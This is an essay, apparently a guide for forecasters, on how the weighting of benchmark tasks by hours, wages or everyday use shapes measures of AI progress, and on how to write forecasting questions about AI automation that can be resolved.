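Forecasters who accept that bottlenecks exist still disagree about how long the bottlenecks will last. Jones and Tonetti's model puts annual growth at only 2.5% in 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace, but at nearly 10% by 2040 if machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 but forecasts at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner than they consider. Dollar weights can't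 settle this dispute over which tasks will still need people in 2040.

### Automation of AI research

Weighting tasks by wages can understate the value of speeding up AI research, because wages measure what the research costs, and most of its benefit goes to other people later. Suppose AI researchers earn 0.1% of all wages and AI doubles their productivity. The rule for small changes gives a gain of 0.1% of output, which is barely worth forecasting. But if AI progress then runs twice as fast, the rest of the economy gets in two years the savings it would have seen in four.

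*Contra Acemoglu on AI* mainly criticizes Acemoglu's estimate for leaving out AI's effect on research. Acemoglu multiplies cost shares by savings, but a modest shift towards research that relies more on computing could double productivity growth. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimate leaves out the same effect. The criticism is fair if someone uses these figures to forecast AI's total effect, but less so if they use them to estimate savings on existing work.

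In Jones and Tonetti's model, bottlenecks hold growth back for decades even though AI can automate the production of ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, contrasts this with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

It is better to forecast the speed of research directly. One could ask how long a laboratory takes to reach a fixed result, or how quickly the time horizon doubles. On Manifold's version of the second question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders gave a 17% or 18% chance to each of four ranges: under 3 months, 3 to 3.5, 3.5 to 4, and 4 to 4.5. A shorter doubling time could also come from more chips or easier tasks, so it is only indirect evidence that AI is doing the research.

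### Dangerous abilities and unpaid work

A wage-weighted score would value an attack on a bank's computers at a few weeks of a security engineer's pay, which is unrelated to the damage the attack would do. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the bottlenecks that slow AI's benefits may speed up its risks, because damaging one link in a chain can be very costly.

Averages are unsuitable here, however the tasks are weighted. With equal weights, for example, a system that fails 99 harmless tasks and completes one catastrophic task would score 1%. A forecaster should assess each ability separately and choose the success rate based on what an attacker would need. If the attacker loses little by failing and the attempts are independent, a system that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. A 50% time horizon would badly understate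 what this attacker can do. Hours are still useful for describing how much expert work an attack used to require.

Unpaid work has no market price, so dollar weights count it as zero even when it takes up much of people's day. People already use AI for some of this work. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and that people ask for sleep advice in the hours before dawn. Hours work well as a weight for such tasks. One can also estimate a price from what a cook or tutor would charge, but many people would never hire one, and a parent's evening with a child is not worth the same as a babysitter's.

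### Weighting by what people use AI for

The economist Tyler Cowen proposes a third kind of weight in Marginal Revolution's *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress*. Many benchmarks use problems chosen for their difficulty, such as Math Olympiad problems, but most people ask AI about recipes, travel plans, homework and ordinary legal matters. Cowen suggests weighting each use by the time people spend on it or, preferably, by what they would pay for it.

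Cowen expects such a measure to show enormous progress since late 2022 but much less from now on, because many everyday answers are already so good that they can hardly improve. Hard benchmarks would continue to show progress, since there are always harder problems. The measure Cowen discusses is probably the most relevant one for forecasting how much better a subscription will be for its current users. Time spent is fairly easy to record, but willingness to pay is harder to observe when one monthly fee covers everything.

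Cowen acknowledges that the weights change as people change what they use AI for. Suppose that 90% of requests are for recipes and 10% for contracts. A new model raises the success rate from 95% to 97% on recipes and from 20% to 60% on contracts, and people respond by asking for equal numbers of each.

| Weights | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old requests (90% recipes) | 87.5% | 93.3% |
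| New requests (50% recipes) | 57.5% | 78.5% |

The new model gains 6 points with the old weights and 21 with the new ones. If a company published its users' success rate each year, that rate would fall from 87.5% to 78.5%, even though the model had improved at both tasks. A forecasting question therefore has to fix the weights in advance. Cowen also suggests estimating how people will use AI in five years and measuring progress on those uses.

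Use weights also favor tasks that AI can already do. People spend little time asking a chatbot to do tasks it always fails at, so those tasks get almost no weight until it stops failing. This makes use weights a poor choice for forecasting which jobs AI will take on next.

### What no weighting can repair

If a system matches the experts on every task in a benchmark, it scores 100% whether the score counts tasks, hours or dollars. The choice of measure therefore can't explain any gap between that score and the system's performance in the wider economy.

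Epoch AI's essay argues that this is roughly what happened with GDPval. GPT-5.2 matched the experts shortly after the benchmark's release, yet AI's economic effects were still muted in February 2026. The essay attributes this gap to the need for benchmarks to be quick to run and grade, which restricts them to clean tasks with a clear end. Brand and Burnham likewise conclude that high scores on GDPval and similar benchmarks wouldn't imply the automation of whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

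The muted economic effects are weaker evidence than they seem that the tasks were unrepresentative. Companies take years to adopt a new technology (Anthropic's estimate allows ten), so the economy would have changed little within months of parity even if the tasks had been perfectly representative. The essay's own trials are stronger evidence. Claude produced a working website whose predictions were wrong, and an article that needed rewriting from scratch after two rounds of feedback with about forty comments.

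Automating a task also changes which tasks matter. If AI gets better at preparing questions for a podcast, the hard part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording. A benchmark made from last year's list of tasks won't include that task.

The order of the tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a sequence of steps in which each handoff between a person and an AI takes time. Suppose a job has four one-hour steps, AI can do two of them, and each handoff takes a person 20 minutes. If AI can do the two middle steps, there are two handoffs and the person saves an hour and 20 minutes. If AI can do only the first and third steps, there are three handoffs and the person saves an hour, even though AI can do 50% of the hours in both cases.

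### Writing a question that can be resolved

The person who writes a question can prevent many of these problems by specifying six things:

1. **A fixed task set.** The question should name the version and say what happens if the developers replace it. Manifold's question on the doubling time accepts an updated set only if it is a clear successor with tasks of comparable difficulty at the same length.
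2. **The source and year of the prices.** Lu and colleagues multiply hours by a government wage figure and then by 1.3 for benefits such as healthcare, and they use the 25th to 75th percentile of wages to give a range. The 1.3 cancels out of a wage-weighted score if every task gets it, but it matters when comparing people's costs with AI's.
3. **A standard of success.** This includes who judges, whether ties count and how reliable the system has to be. Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* requires 80% reliability by METR's estimate. For a typical model, that is about as demanding as a 15-hour horizon at 50%.
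4. **A limit on AI spending.** It should cover failed attempts, and the question should also limit running time and human help. Manifold has a question on the Remote Labor Index that requires "realistic deployment constraints", which leaves room for argument about a system that costs more than the freelancer.
5. **Both weighted scores.** The question should require the time-weighted and wage-weighted scores and say which one decides the answer.
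6. **A publisher and a deadline.** The Remote Labor Index question counts only official releases from the benchmark's developers. The 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 came from Anthropic, so by the letter of the rules it doesn't count until one of them publishes it.

Take the vague question "Will AI be able to do most freelance work by the end of 2027?" A version that someone could resolve is:

> By December 31, 2027, will one AI system complete Remote Labor Index projects worth at least half of the original 240 projects' total price? That total is $143,991, based on the prices the professionals reported in 2025. A project counts as complete if human evaluators judge the work at least as good as the professional's. The system gets one attempt of up to 24 hours at each project, with no human help, and may spend at most $36,000 on all 240, including failures. The Center for AI Safety or Scale Labs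 must publish the time-weighted and wage-weighted scores by March 31, 2028. The wage-weighted score decides the answer, and the question is void if neither organization publishes that score by the deadline.

The spending limit is a quarter of what the professionals charged, or $150 a project on average. The developers have published only unweighted scores for recent models, so the question writer should ask them beforehand whether they will also release the dollar-weighted and time-weighted scores. The time-weighted score is a useful check on the dollar-weighted one because the most expensive project accounts for 16% of the dollars.

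"Will AI soon be as good as professionals at computer work?" needs more repair, because "soon", "as good" and "computer work" are all undefined. Here is one way to make it precise:

> What will be the highest time-weighted score of any AI system on the 220 public GDPval tasks by December 31, 2027? The weights are the human completion times in the 2025 release. A task counts if at least two of three experts from the occupation, who don't know which output is the AI's, rate the AI's first output at least as good as the professional's. The AI may cost at most 10% of what the task's human completion time would cost at the occupation's median US wage for May 2025. An independent evaluator named in advance must publish the time-weighted and wage-weighted scores by March 31, 2028. Without that report, the question is void.

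This version of the question is about working time, so the time-weighted score determines the answer. Forecasters should give ranges at least 10 points wide, because how the single 100-hour task is judged can change the score by almost 5 points.
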